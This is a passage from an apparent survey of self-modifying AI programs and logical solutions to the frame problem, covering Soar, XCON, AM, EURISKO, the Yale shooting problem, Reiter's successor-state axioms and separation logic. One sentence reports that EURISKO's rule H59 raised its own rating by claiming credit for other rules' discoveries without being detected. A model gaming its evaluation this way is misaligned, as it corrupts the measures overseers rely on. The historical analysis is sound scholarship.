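programmer who had written such a rule by hand could analyse and rewrite it, but Soar had no way to examine its own rules, which were compiled code. Chunking could only add rules, not change or delete them. Soar could reason about the problem it was solving, but matching was a fixed process below that level, and added knowledge could not shorten or stop it.

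Tambe and colleagues solved the problem from outside the program, by restricting the language for writing rules so that the effort of matching any chunk could grow only in proportion to its size. This guaranteed that one kind of side effect could not occur, whatever Soar later learned. But people then had to describe their tasks in a less expressive language.

### Ten thousand rules without a slowdown

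Tambe and colleagues found chunks that were very slow to match in only four of several dozen tasks in Soar's history. But many rules that were each quick to match might together slow a system too. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) treat slow individual rules and slowdowns from interactions across rules as separate parts of the utility problem.

Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested whether a large number of rules would slow down Dispatcher-Soar, a program that queries a database to work out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems. The number of partial matches per decision, a standard measure of matching effort, did not rise, although earlier results with smaller systems had suggested that matching would become much slower. None of the explanations that Doorenbos and colleagues tried could account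 for this. The total time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules learned, but Dispatcher-Soar needed fewer decisions per problem as it learned. The first problem took 3,143 decisions, while the average over all 200 was about 325.

This was the largest set of rules any AI system had learned, and adding them had done little harm. Even so, Dispatcher-Soar showed no sign of improving at an accelerating rate. On a separate set of ten problems, its learning brought large gains at first and smaller ones later. About 38 percent of the chunks stored answers from the database, and another 30 percent helped it choose between methods it already had. Zito-Wolf points out that explanation-based learning can't absorb knowledge that is not already implied by what the program knows. The rules helped the program reach old conclusions faster, and forecasting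 side effects would not have changed that, because the limit was on the kinds of change that chunking could generate.

Measuring speed could also hide worse plans. In *On the Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom describe how a learned rule can supply a solution so readily that the program misses a better one it would have found before learning the rule. For example, a program that has learned a route to the station may plan the trip faster but stop searching before it finds a shorter route.

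Another remedy for the utility problem was forgetting. Kennedy (2006) reports success with a version of Soar that deleted learned rules that had gone unused for a set time. This method requires no prediction and little computation. However, a rule for a rare emergency would also go unused for long periods, so its usage record would look the same as a useless rule's.

### XCON and its human maintainers

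People also have trouble editing large rule-based programs. The best-known case is XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its machines. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor.

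Wright (1993) called this upkeep the most serious drawback of XCON's approach. XCON's maintainers had to keep the rules up to date, consistent and valid, while DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the underlying product knowledge changed each year. Keeping the rules up to date mainly required information about the products. Keeping them consistent required knowing which other rules a change would affect, so unforeseen side effects would cause trouble there. DEC's figures do not separate these two kinds of work, so we cannot infer from the rate of change how much of the difficulty came from predicting the effects of changes.

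XCON kept working while half its rules changed each year because skilled people made the changes and knew what a correct configuration was. A self-modifying program of the same size would have to make the changes and judge whether the results were correct itself, as well as find the improvements.

### AM and the missing heuristics

Lenat's earlier program AM, completed in 1976, was meant to find new ideas, whereas PRODIGY and Soar were meant to become faster at tasks they could already do. AM started from simple concepts about sets and reached numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it eventually stopped making discoveries.

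Lenat's first explanation was that AM's concepts had outgrown its heuristics. Rules suited to sets gave poor guidance about numbers, and AM could not invent better ones. Letting the program discover heuristics too, as EURISKO later tried to do, seemed a simple cure at the time. Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that this turned out to be much harder than anyone had realised.

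AM is a useful test case for the frame problem because it stalled even though it never edited its heuristics, so bad side effects from such edits could not have been the cause. Lenat also required the condition part of every rule to give its answer within a tenth of a second, without altering lists, functions or shared variables. AM's heuristics still did the same things when given the same inputs, but its newer concepts were not the inputs Lenat had written the heuristics for, so AM failed to generate good changes.

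### Lenat and Brown on representation

Lenat and Brown then offered a deeper explanation, that AM owed its early success to LISP. LISP has mathematical roots, and a short LISP function can define a simple mathematical idea. A small change to the function often defines another one. For example, the test for whether two lists are equal compares their items pair by pair until the lists end. Deleting the comparison leaves a test for whether the lists have the same length. AM made this change on its way to discovering numbers.

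Heuristics written as long pieces of LISP did not have this property, and EURISKO did better only after Lenat split its rules into short, labelled slots. Lenat (1983) compared this work to what McCarthy had done for mathematics by designing LISP. The new language for heuristics had built-in connections to its subject, some designed and some evolved.

This too is a failure to generate good changes. A nonsensical heuristic is useless, but it need not damage anything else. Representation also affects prediction, because in a language where small edits usually make small, meaningful changes in behaviour, a program can edit with some confidence without working out every consequence. Reflective bootstrapping is difficult because each new subject may require a new language of this kind. People designed LISP, and Lenat did much of the work on the language for heuristics.

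### CYRANO and the cycle of discovery

Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt the two programs under the name CYRANO. An early version reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepted Lenat and Brown's account as correct but incomplete. A discovery program keeps adding to the vocabulary in which it searches, so it needs a good starting language and must also express each new concept in a form it can build on.

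CANONIZE, AM's most productive rule, failed this test. It took two ways of comparing things, one looser than the other, and looked for a way to rewrite the things so that any two that matched under the looser comparison would also match under the stricter one. AM had a strict comparison (two lists are equal) and a looser one (they have the same length). CANONIZE found that it could replace every item in a list with the symbol T, so that (dog, cat, fish) and (red, green, blue) both become (T, T, T). Lenat saw that these lists of Ts behaved like the counting numbers and named them "numbers".

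AM used CANONIZE only once. The rule appeared general, but Lenat's code for it recognised only a few relations between lists, such as those that result from adding, deleting or reordering items. The rule did not work on numbers, the concept it had just created. It also never recorded its finding that equal length sorts all lists into separate groups. That fact remained in the rule's code, where no other rule could use it. Haase (1987) argued that such rules break the cycle of discovery, because the output of one round cannot serve as the input to the next.

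CYRANO's version was supposed to create the groups themselves as concepts, such as the class of all lists with five items. It might then sort numbers into further groups in the same way. Haase expected this but had not yet seen it.

Even if the cycle continues unbroken, a program has to choose which concepts to keep. Suppose it has 20 concepts and one way of combining any two. The first round has 20 × 20 = 400 possible combinations. If the program keeps them all, the second round starts with 420 concepts and allows 176,400 combinations, and the third allows about 31 billion. The program therefore has to discard most new concepts early. CYRANO's remaining obstacle was judging which ones to discard. Its one test removed groupings that overlapped too much to distinguish anything. Haase wrote in 1987 that the program had otherwise not advanced far enough to show how to remove bad abstractions.

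Haase also explained why a discovery program must eventually modify itself. As its vocabulary grows, its search methods become less effective, and its performance declines unless it revises them. EURISKO was meant to prevent this decline by using heuristics to revise its heuristics. Haase thought this could not keep the whole system consistent when the only measure of consistency was the heuristics' overall performance. A drop in overall performance may not be traceable to a particular change.

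### What access to its own interpreter gives a program

One possible explanation is that EURISKO and Soar had too little access to their own workings. Brian Smith's language 3-Lisp, from the early 1980s, largely removed that restriction. A 3-Lisp program could pause and run code at the level of its interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. That code could inspect and change the expression being evaluated, the current values of the program's variables and the work that remained to be done, and then let the program continue. In principle, another interpreter ran the first one, and so on without end, but the computer created these levels only when a program needed them.

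Maes's *Computational reflection* defines a reflective system as one that contains a representation of aspects of itself, causally connected to them so that a change in either produces the corresponding change in the other. The representation is therefore always accurate, and the program can change itself by changing the representation. But Maes adds that no representation contains complete information about what it represents, and that some kernel of the system always has to stay fixed, because a program can modify itself only so far and still run.

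A program can have an accurate picture of its current state without predicting what it will do next. If the scheduler that rounds its scores were written in 3-Lisp, it could inspect every fact needed to work out that C will go first, but nothing in 3-Lisp would make it draw that conclusion. Causal connection ensures that the edit and its consequences take effect.

The practical tools that Maes describes mostly deal with problems after they start. In one example, a LISP function searches upwards through a tree of concepts that a user has accidentally made circular, so it would loop until the computer ran out of memory. A programmer can attach a monitor that waits for that error, checks whether the tree is circular, and either stops with an explanation or continues with more memory. This makes the program more robust, but only because the programmer thought of circular trees beforehand.

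Smith later reserved the word "reflective" for systems that also represent themselves in relation to the world around them. Such a system could detect, for instance, that its data misrepresented their subject. This would help a program evaluate its own changes. Maes wrote that nobody had yet built a reflective system by this definition.

In 2005, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis connected self-improvement with brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail in circumstances their designers did not expect. They proposed that a program should notice when something is wrong, assess the problem and respond, if necessary by changing how it makes decisions. They called this the metacognitive loop. It treats the difficulty mainly as a failure to judge results, since a program that can detect and repair damage does not have to foresee it. But the program can detect damage only if the damage violates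 one of its expectations. In EURISKO, for example, the rule H59 raised its own rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries, and nothing seemed wrong.

### Too little computing power

Some of these failures would have mattered less on faster machines. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that programs that reason from first principles were usually too slow for large real-world problems on the computers of the time, because they advanced in very small steps. Only researchers used them. A program that deduced all the consequences of an edit would have been reasoning in this way. Practical systems relied on ready-made tactics, which were faster but less useful for predicting the effects of a change that their programmers had not considered.

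More computing power would also have allowed more trials. COMPOSER could have solved each problem with and without every candidate rule, and PALO could have worked through its thousands of examples. Exhaustive search could even have found some of AM's concepts. Haase noted that the first definition of multiplication was one small edit away from AM's starting point, and the operation of finding a number's divisors was only five edits away. Concepts many more edits away would have been out of reach, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. In BIN-WORLD, no amount of speed would have helped if the learning component could not express a useful rule.

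### The frame problem as a reconstruction

These researchers explained the stall in terms of heuristics, representation, broken cycles and the computation needed to match rules, but not the frame problem. Anyone who argues that the frame problem was the specific barrier to self-improvement must therefore reinterpret failures that the programs' builders explained differently.

Its best support may be Lenat's argument that a rule of thumb is useful only if people can observe its subject and that subject changes gradually and slowly. Stock prices are easy to record but may change so quickly that a rule about them is out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the work of finding it. A rule about how to improve a program has that program as its subject, so each edit it recommends changes the thing it describes. The faster the program changes, the sooner its record of past edits goes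 out of date. COMPOSER deleted its statistics each time it adopted a new rule because it could not tell which measurements were still valid.

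## Logical solutions to the frame problem, 1986 to 2001

Logicians wanted a program to do the opposite of COMPOSER and keep every belief that an action gave it no reason to doubt. By 1985, McCarthy thought that non-monotonic logics had essentially made this possible. In 1986, two researchers at Yale found that the idea failed on an example with three actions.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. Moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rule that moving never changes colour is therefore false, and a rule that lists its exceptions requires someone to think of them all beforehand.

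McCarthy proposed a persistence rule, under which a fact that holds before an event still holds after it unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event in that situation. He combined this rule with circumscription, which adds an axiom to a theory so that, roughly, nothing is abnormal unless the other axioms require it. The single persistence rule then replaces all the frame axioms, and only changes need their own axioms.

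### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, applied this method to a person and a gun. They used four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, *S0*.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. If someone shoots the person with a loaded gun, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
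4. Any fact that holds before an event, and is not abnormal with respect to it, holds afterwards.

Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. We expect the person to die, but two histories satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible.

| Situation | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| *S0*, at the start | alive | alive |
| *S1*, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
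| *S2*, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| *S3*, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| What is abnormal | "alive", with respect to shooting | "loaded", with respect to waiting |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the expected history because no axiom states that firing empties it.)

In the unwanted history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. The axioms don't explain this, but they allow it. Every possible history contains at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in *S2*, axiom 3 makes "alive" abnormal when the gun is fired. If it is not loaded in *S2*, it became unloaded during the wait, which is abnormal by axiom 4. Each history in the table has exactly one abnormality, so circumscription does not favor either.

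A conclusion follows from the circumscribed theory only if it is true in both histories. The program can therefore prove that the person is alive until the shot, but only that the person is either alive or dead afterwards.

The same problem could arise with the scheduler that rounds its scores. Suppose its last choice was A. It then rounds the scores, changes the date format used by *log*, and runs *pick* again on the list C, B, A. In the expected history, *pick* chooses C. In an equally minimal history, the change to *log* undoes the rounding, and *pick* chooses A.

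Hanks and McDermott got the same two histories from Reiter's default logic and from a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent. A different notation for time also gave the same result, so the problem did not come from the details of circumscription or the situation calculus.

### Postponing the abnormality

People reach the expected history by starting at *S0* and working forwards, assuming at each step that things are normal. Working backwards from the end can produce the unwanted history. If nothing abnormal happened at the shooting, the person is alive in *S3*, so the gun was not loaded and something abnormal must have happened during the wait. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic that selects the histories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. It selects the expected history because that history's one abnormality occurs at the shooting, after the wait.

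Hanks and McDermott accepted that this preference captures simple persistence, but noted that it would be less reasonable if several years passed between the wait and the shot. It also seems poorly suited to finding faults. If a program installs three edits and then detects that *pick* behaves differently, postponing the abnormality as long as possible attributes the change to the last edit, whichever edit caused it.

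Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a user could specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities, and this too gave the right answer. Hanks and McDermott thought such repairs gave up the method's original attraction, which was that a single general axiom would minimise abnormalities in the right way. With the repairs, someone had to work out which conclusions were sensible and then find an axiom that produced them.

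### Listing what can cause a change

Andrew Haas suggested, and Lenhart Schubert developed, a different approach that used ordinary logic without defaults. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, illustrates it with the colour of a wall. Under an effect law, painting or wallpapering a wall changes its colour. An explanation closure axiom is the converse, that if the colour changed, someone painted or wallpapered the wall. It follows that if nobody did either, the colour has not changed.

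Schubert solved a version of the Yale shooting problem in which Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6 and fires it between times 10 and 12. Under a closure axiom, a gun stops being loaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its cylinder. Joe does none of these between 6 and 10, so the gun is still loaded when he fires. Schubert then solved about a dozen similar problems that Erik Sandewall had collected as tests for non-monotonic logics. Sandewall had found in 1991 that most of the popular logics failed on them.

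The proof requires complete knowledge of what can unload a gun and of what Joe did. Schubert thought that people often have the second kind of knowledge, because someone who makes a plan also decides what will not happen during it. A self-modifying program that keeps a record of its edits is in a similar position, as long as nothing else changes its files.

Complete knowledge of what can cause a change is harder to obtain. Schubert's 1990 paper *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* suggests that the method's ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain.

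### Deriving Reiter's axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined effect laws and closure laws into a single formula for each fluent, the successor-state axiom. To derive it for a fluent *F*, let *do(a, s)* be the situation that follows when someone carries out action *a* in situation *s*. Let *On(a, s)* be the condition under which the action makes *F* true, and *Off(a, s)* the condition under which it makes *F* false. For any action that is possible in *s*, we have four laws:

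1. If *On(a, s)*, then *F* is true in *do(a, s)*.
2. If *Off(a, s)*, then *F* is false in *do(a, s)*.
3. If *F* is false in *s* and true in *do(a, s)*, then *On(a, s)*.
4. If *F* is true in *s* and false in *do(a, s)*, then *Off(a, s)*.

Laws 1 and 2 describe effects. Laws 3 and 4 state that *F* changes in no other way. Together they are equivalent to one formula:

*F(do(a, s)) if and only if On(a, s), or F(s) and not Off(a, s)*

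To prove it from left to right, suppose *F* is true after the action. If *F* was false before, law 3 gives *On(a, s)*. If *F* was true before, *Off(a, s)* cannot hold, because law 2 would then make *F* false. In the other direction, if *On(a, s)* holds, law 1 makes *F* true. If *F* was true and *Off(a, s)* does not hold, *F* stays true, because by law 4 it could become false only if *Off(a, s)* held. Reiter also had to assume that *On* and *Off* never hold together, because laws 1 and 2 would contradict each other if they did.

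In Brachman and Levesque's (2003) example, dropping a fragile object breaks it and repairing an object makes it unbroken. If nothing else breaks or repairs objects, an object is broken after an action if and only if either it is fragile and the action was dropping it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. This formula covers painting, moving and every other action without naming them.

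The Yale shooting problem now has a short solution. It needs two successor-state axioms:

- The gun is loaded after *a* if and only if *a* is loading it, or it was loaded before and *a* is not unloading it.
- The person is alive after *a* if and only if the person was alive before and *a* is not shooting with a loaded gun.

The gun is loaded in *S1* because someone has just loaded it. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the first axiom implies that the gun is still loaded in *S2*. This rules out the history in which waiting unloads the gun. The second axiom implies that the person survives the shot only if the gun is not loaded in *S2*, so the person dies.

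This proof uses the fact that waiting and unloading are different actions. People take that for granted, but a logic needs axioms for it, because otherwise the two names could refer to the same action.

### How many axioms remain

McCarthy and Hayes needed nearly *mn* frame axioms for *n* actions and *m* fluents. Reiter's method needs *m* successor-state axioms and *n* precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. The counts in the table exclude the axioms that distinguish the actions from one another and, as before, are based on three fluents and one edit for each procedure of the scheduler.

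| Procedures in the program | Pairings of edits and fluents (*mn*) | Reiter's axioms (*m + n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 75 | 20 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 400 |

The saving depends on Hayes's observation that most events make small, local changes. Each axiom has to describe every action that can change its fluent. If most edits changed most fluents, there would still be only 400 axioms, but each would be very long.

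Successor-state axioms are still standard. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) defines a basic action theory with one such axiom for each fluent, and *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) equates solving the frame problem with giving every fluent in a domain such an axiom.

### The completeness assumption

Reiter's full title describes the solution as simple "(sometimes)". The solution works when the known effect laws cover every way a fluent can change. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) calls this a metatheoretic assumption, meaning an assumption about the set of laws rather than one of the laws. Under this assumption, one can generate the closure laws automatically, whereas Schubert had to write his by hand. Both methods worked only for actions with a single possible outcome. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list further limits of their version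 of the situation calculus, including its lack of hidden events, simultaneous actions and continuous actions.

Schubert thought the assumption failed in realistically complex domains and even in some simple ones. A robot that goes to a table may also end up next to a chair near the table, and whether it does may depend on details of its path that the description leaves out. We therefore can't conclude that the robot is next to something if and only if it went there. We can still say that the robot is next to the chair only if it went to the chair or to something nearby. This weaker condition lets us prove that many things have not changed, although we can't use it to predict every change.

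The scheduler shows what happens when the list of causes is incomplete. Let *Best* be true when *pick* chooses the most valuable task from the list C, B, A, and suppose that the original decimal scores measure value correctly, so the right choice is A. A programmer might write:

*Best* is true after an edit if and only if

- the edit restores the original *score* while *pick* compares scores correctly, or
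- *Best* was true before, and the edit does not reverse the comparison in *pick*.

The formula is short and determines, for every possible edit, whether *Best* stays true. But it wrongly implies that *Best* stays true when the scores are rounded. The programmer must already know that rounding belongs on the list of edits that break *pick*, and the logic does not help them discover this.

Under McCarthy and Hayes's method, if a frame axiom was missing, a program could not prove that something stayed the same. If a successor-state axiom omits an effect, the program can prove that something stayed the same when it actually changed. The second mistake is worse for a program deciding whether to install an edit, because it could make the program accept a bad edit, while the first might make it reject a good one.

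Instead of listing edits one by one, the programmer could write a general rule that an edit makes *Best* false if A is no longer the first task with the highest score under the new *score*. This rule covers rounding and any other change to *score*. But to apply it to a particular edit, the program has to work out what *pick* will do by calculating the new scores of the three tasks and comparing them. That is quick for one list, but the program could not check every possible list by trying them one at a time.

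The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robot can safely assume the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has revised every belief its action affected, and that it is unclear how the robot could ever know it had revised them all.

### A circuit with two switches

Successor-state axioms have to cover indirect effects as well as direct ones. It would be easier to write down only an action's direct effects, plus some general facts about how things depend on each other, and let the program derive the indirect effects. Thielscher shows why the obvious way of doing this fails.

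A battery, two switches and a light form a circuit. The light is on if and only if both switches are closed. At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. Someone closes switch 1. If only that changes, we have:

*switch 1 closed, switch 2 closed, light off*

This breaks the general fact about the circuit, so something else must change. Turning the light on would restore consistency, but so would opening switch 2:

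- **Expected result:** switch 1 closed, switch 2 closed, light on.
- **Unwanted result:** switch 1 closed, switch 2 open, light off.

Both repairs satisfy the constraint, and each changes one thing besides switch 1, so preferring the smallest change does not settle which is right. If we see that switch 1 is closed and the light is off, we can correctly infer that switch 2 is open, but the light being off does not cause switch 2 to open. An "if and only if" constraint does not specify the direction of causation.

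One could avoid the problem by writing every indirect effect into the laws for each action, but the number of laws grows quickly. If one switch belongs to *n* separate circuits, each with its own second switch and light, a full description of operating it requires 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. In the worst case, adding one new constraint would mean rewriting all the laws.

### Causal laws

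Thielscher keeps the simple action laws and adds causal relationships. The one for this circuit is that closing switch 1 causes the light to go on, provided that switch 2 is closed. The method works in steps:

1. Apply the direct effect, so that switch 1 is closed, and leave everything else as it was.
2. Record the direct effect in a list of effects so far.
3. Look for a causal relationship whose cause is on that list and whose condition holds. Here, it is the one that turns on the light.
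4. Apply it, add "light on" to the list, and continue until the state satisfies all the constraints.

No relationship leads from the light to switch 2, so switch 2 stays closed. The same method also handles chains of effects. If the light activates a detector, another relationship applies once "light on" is on the list.

The method needs the list of effects because the same intermediate state can call for different repairs. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can never both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the first should spring open. The intermediate state has both switches closed regardless of which one was just moved, so the list of effects is needed to determine which one should open.

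Thielscher gives a procedure that derives the causal relationships from the constraints and a statement of which fluents may influence which others, so a designer does not have to write them all by hand. For code, some of the information about influence is easy to get. If *pick* calls *score*, the scores may influence the choice, but nothing in the scheduler lets the choice influence the order of the list. With that information, the scheduler could no longer explain its new scores by inferring that the list had changed its order.

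Causal laws also reduce what a programmer has to foresee. For example, the scheduler could have a rule that a tie for the top score between A and a task ahead of it causes *pick* not to choose A. The rule does not mention rounding, so it would apply equally to an edit that cut off the decimals or capped all scores at 7. The programmer has to know how *pick* handles ties but does not have to imagine every edit that might create one. The program still has to calculate the new scores before it can apply the rule.

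### Compiling causes into successor-state axioms

Fangzhen Lin's 1995 paper *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* combined causal laws with Reiter's axioms. It introduced a predicate *Caused*, which states that something causes a fluent to be true or false in a situation. A fluent is true after an action if something caused it to be true, or if it was true before and nothing caused it to be false. Lin applied circumscription to *Caused* instead of to abnormality, so the theory assumes as few causes as possible. In the Yale shooting problem, the gun could no longer become unloaded during the wait, because nothing would have caused that change.

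Lin's example was a suitcase with two latches, with the rule that both latches being up causes the suitcase to be open. In a later online discussion at Commonsense Reasoning, Peter Grünwald objected that it is not clear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. The objection has less force for a program, because the instructions that set a value are in the code.

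*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes software that does the derivation. Lin introduces the problem with an example from programming. In a large C program, it is hard to work out how changing the value of one pointer (a variable that refers to a place in memory) affects the others, even though the principle is simple. When a pointer's value changes, so does the value of every other pointer to the same place.

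Lin demonstrates the software on toy blocks. A user writes that stacking block 1 on block 2 causes block 1 to be on block 2, and adds a few general rules, for instance that a block on another block is not on the table. From these the software produces a complete STRIPS description:

- **Preconditions:** block 1 is on the table, and both blocks are clear.
- **Add list:** block 1 is on block 2.
- **Delete list:** block 1 is on the table; block 2 is clear.

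The software removed the need to write delete lists by hand, which had caused many errors in STRIPS. However, it worked only for a fixed, finite set of objects, because it replaced every general rule with all its particular cases. One of its steps could also take a very long time in the worst case. It could derive only side effects that followed from the rules, so without the rule about pointers, it would have produced a list that looked complete but omitted the side effect.

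### When an edit adds something new

So far, the scheduler has had a fixed set of procedures, but a program that improves itself will eventually add a new procedure. Suppose the scheduler adds *cache*, which stores the task that *pick* chose for each list, and changes *pick* to check *cache* before comparing scores. This saves time when the same list comes up again.

Adding the procedure *cache* to a program creates new fluents, such as the procedure's text, and new actions, such as editing it. If the program already has 100 procedures, each with three fluents and one edit, the addition creates 603 new pairs of an edit and a fluent it might change. The new edit could affect any of the 300 existing fluents, and each of the 101 edits could affect the three new ones.

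Reiter's axioms already cover the new edit, because the variable *a* ranges over all actions. Any edit that is not on a fluent's list of causes leaves that fluent unchanged. The axiom for *Best* therefore implies that no edit to *cache* can affect which task *pick* chooses, even though *pick* now reads its answer from *cache*.

Entries that were correct when the programmer listed them can also become wrong when the program adds *cache*. The axiom for *Best* implies that restoring the original *score* repairs the choice. But if *pick* chose C while the scores were rounded, *cache* has stored C for that list, so *pick* still returns C after the program restores the decimals.

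Schubert had discussed the same complaint about closure axioms. In a richer world, a wall may also change colour because someone sprays, tiles or panels it. He replied that effect laws have the same weakness, since a painter with paint and a brush may still fail because the paint has dried out. He also thought Reiter's method eased the difficulty, because a computer can generate new closure axioms whenever someone adds an effect law, which saves rewriting them by hand. The method does not show whether the new set of effect laws is complete, and a program that keeps adding procedures has to establish that again after every addition.

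*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) deals with the formal part of this for agents built around language models. It describes changes to an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. When a change introduces a new basic fluent, the description of the change must give it a value. A construction then settles the fluents one by one. It stops if the rules make a fluent both true and false, or if they fail to settle the value of a fluent that depends on others. If it finishes and the result satisfies all the constraints, that result is the only possible next configuration. This would catch a contradiction or a new fluent with no value. However, an old fluent keeps its value when no rule supports a change, so a missing rule about *cache* would presumably go unnoticed.

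### Elaboration tolerance

By 1999, McCarthy was calling the property that such representations lacked "elaboration tolerance". A representation has this property if people can extend it to new circumstances without starting again. He illustrated it with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. He devised about 20 variants, including one that adds a bridge. A person sees at once that the bridge matters, but a program cannot represent it if its description of the puzzle consists only of the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on one bank.

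McCarthy ranked elaborations by how much they disturb a theory. Adding a sentence is the easiest, changing the value of a parameter comes next, and adding an argument to a function or predicate is a larger change. In the scheduler, for example, the value of a task might start to depend on the time of day. *Score* then needs a time as well as a task, and every stored sentence about scores has to change.

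McCarthy thought that elaboration tolerance required non-monotonic reasoning, and Reiter's axiom illustrates the reason. Suppose the scheduler learns that a certain edit to *cache* makes *pick* choose badly, and adds this as a new sentence. The axiom for *Best* implies that the same edit does not affect the choice, so the theory becomes inconsistent. Someone has to withdraw the axiom and derive a new one. Under McCarthy's earlier method, adding that *Best* is abnormal with respect to this edit would have been enough, because the persistence rule already allows for exceptions. Reiter's method avoids the unwanted history in the Yale shooting problem by assuming that the list of causes is complete, which makes it harder to add new causes later.

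### Changing the laws of action

If some of a program's laws about its own edits are wrong, it needs a way to correct them without discarding the rest. *Action Theory Evolution* (2008) traces formal work on updating descriptions of actions to a 1996 paper by Li and Pereira. In 2000, Liberatore described a framework that could introduce new effect laws to explain an event. For instance, if the scheduler finds that *pick* has chosen C, it could add a law that rounding causes this. Another recent edit might explain the event equally well, so the scheduler would need further trials to tell which explanation is right.

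*On Action Theory Change* (2014) distinguishes effect laws, which state what an action does, from executability laws, which state when the action is possible, and static laws, which hold in every state. It covers both removing a law and adding one, and aims to change as little else as possible. It criticizes an earlier method for removing more than necessary.

The three types of law can conflict in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the scheduler has a static law that *pick* always chooses the most valuable task, and an executability law that the scheduler can always install the rounding edit. A trial shows that *pick* chooses C after rounding, so the scheduler adds an effect law saying so. Together, the effect law and the static law imply that no state can follow the rounding edit, so the edit is impossible. But the scheduler has just installed it in the trial. To keep the executability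 law, the scheduler has to withdraw the static law or weaken it, perhaps to "*pick* chooses the most valuable task unless the scores are rounded".

Deciding how far to weaken the static law requires judgement. A single trial on the list C, B, A is consistent with rounding being harmful on every list, only on lists with close scores, or only on lists where a less valuable task comes first. The smallest change would exempt only this list, and the scheduler would still apply the law to all the others, including B, C, A, where rounding causes the same kind of mistake.

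## Proving that an edit preserves behaviour, 1995 to 2026

Testing a program on one list of tasks does not show how it will behave on others. A proof can cover every list, but only if someone first specifies exactly what the program should do. Programmers do this with a precondition, which describes the states in which a procedure may run, and a postcondition, which describes the state it must leave behind. Together they form the procedure's contract.

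Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter pointed out in 1995 that contracts have a frame problem too. Suppose the contract for *log* is that when it finishes, the last entry in the record is the task *pick* chose. A version of *log* that wrote the entry and then emptied the list of waiting tasks would meet this contract. To rule it out, the contract must also specify what *log* leaves unchanged. Listing every unchanged variable makes contracts long and hard to maintain, particularly when programmers later add variables that the old contracts do not mention. Borgida and his colleagues instead adapted the closure laws behind Reiter's successor-state axioms. For each variable, the specification lists the procedures that can change it, and it follows that no other procedure does.

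One can also attach the information to the procedure as a frame condition, which Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018) define as the part of a contract that specifies what program state a call may change. For *log*, that would be only the record. But a list of names is reliable only if different names refer to different places in memory.

### Two cells and the frame rule

Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* shows how storing a value under one name can change the value under another. Suppose *x* and *y* both hold 0, and a program stores 2 in *x*. If *x* and *y* are two names for the same cell, *y* now holds 2 as well, so we can conclude that *y* still holds 0 only if we know the cells are different.

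Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, closes this gap with a new kind of "and". The statement *P* ∗ *Q* is true if one can divide the memory into two parts that do not overlap, so that *P* is true of one part and *Q* of the other. The frame rule then reads:

*If* {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, *then* {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

Here *C* is a piece of code, *P* its precondition and *Q* its postcondition. *R* can be any statement about the rest of memory, as long as *C* does not assign to any variable in *R*. O'Hearn's 2019 review, *Separation Logic*, explains that the rule's name is a homage to the frame problem in artificial intelligence.

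The review's main example links two cells into a loop. Suppose *x* refers to cell 10 and *y* to cell 42, and both cells hold 0.

| | Cell 10 (*x*) | Cell 42 (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After storing *y* in the cell at *x* | 42 | 0 |
| After storing *x* in the cell at *y* | 42 | 10 |

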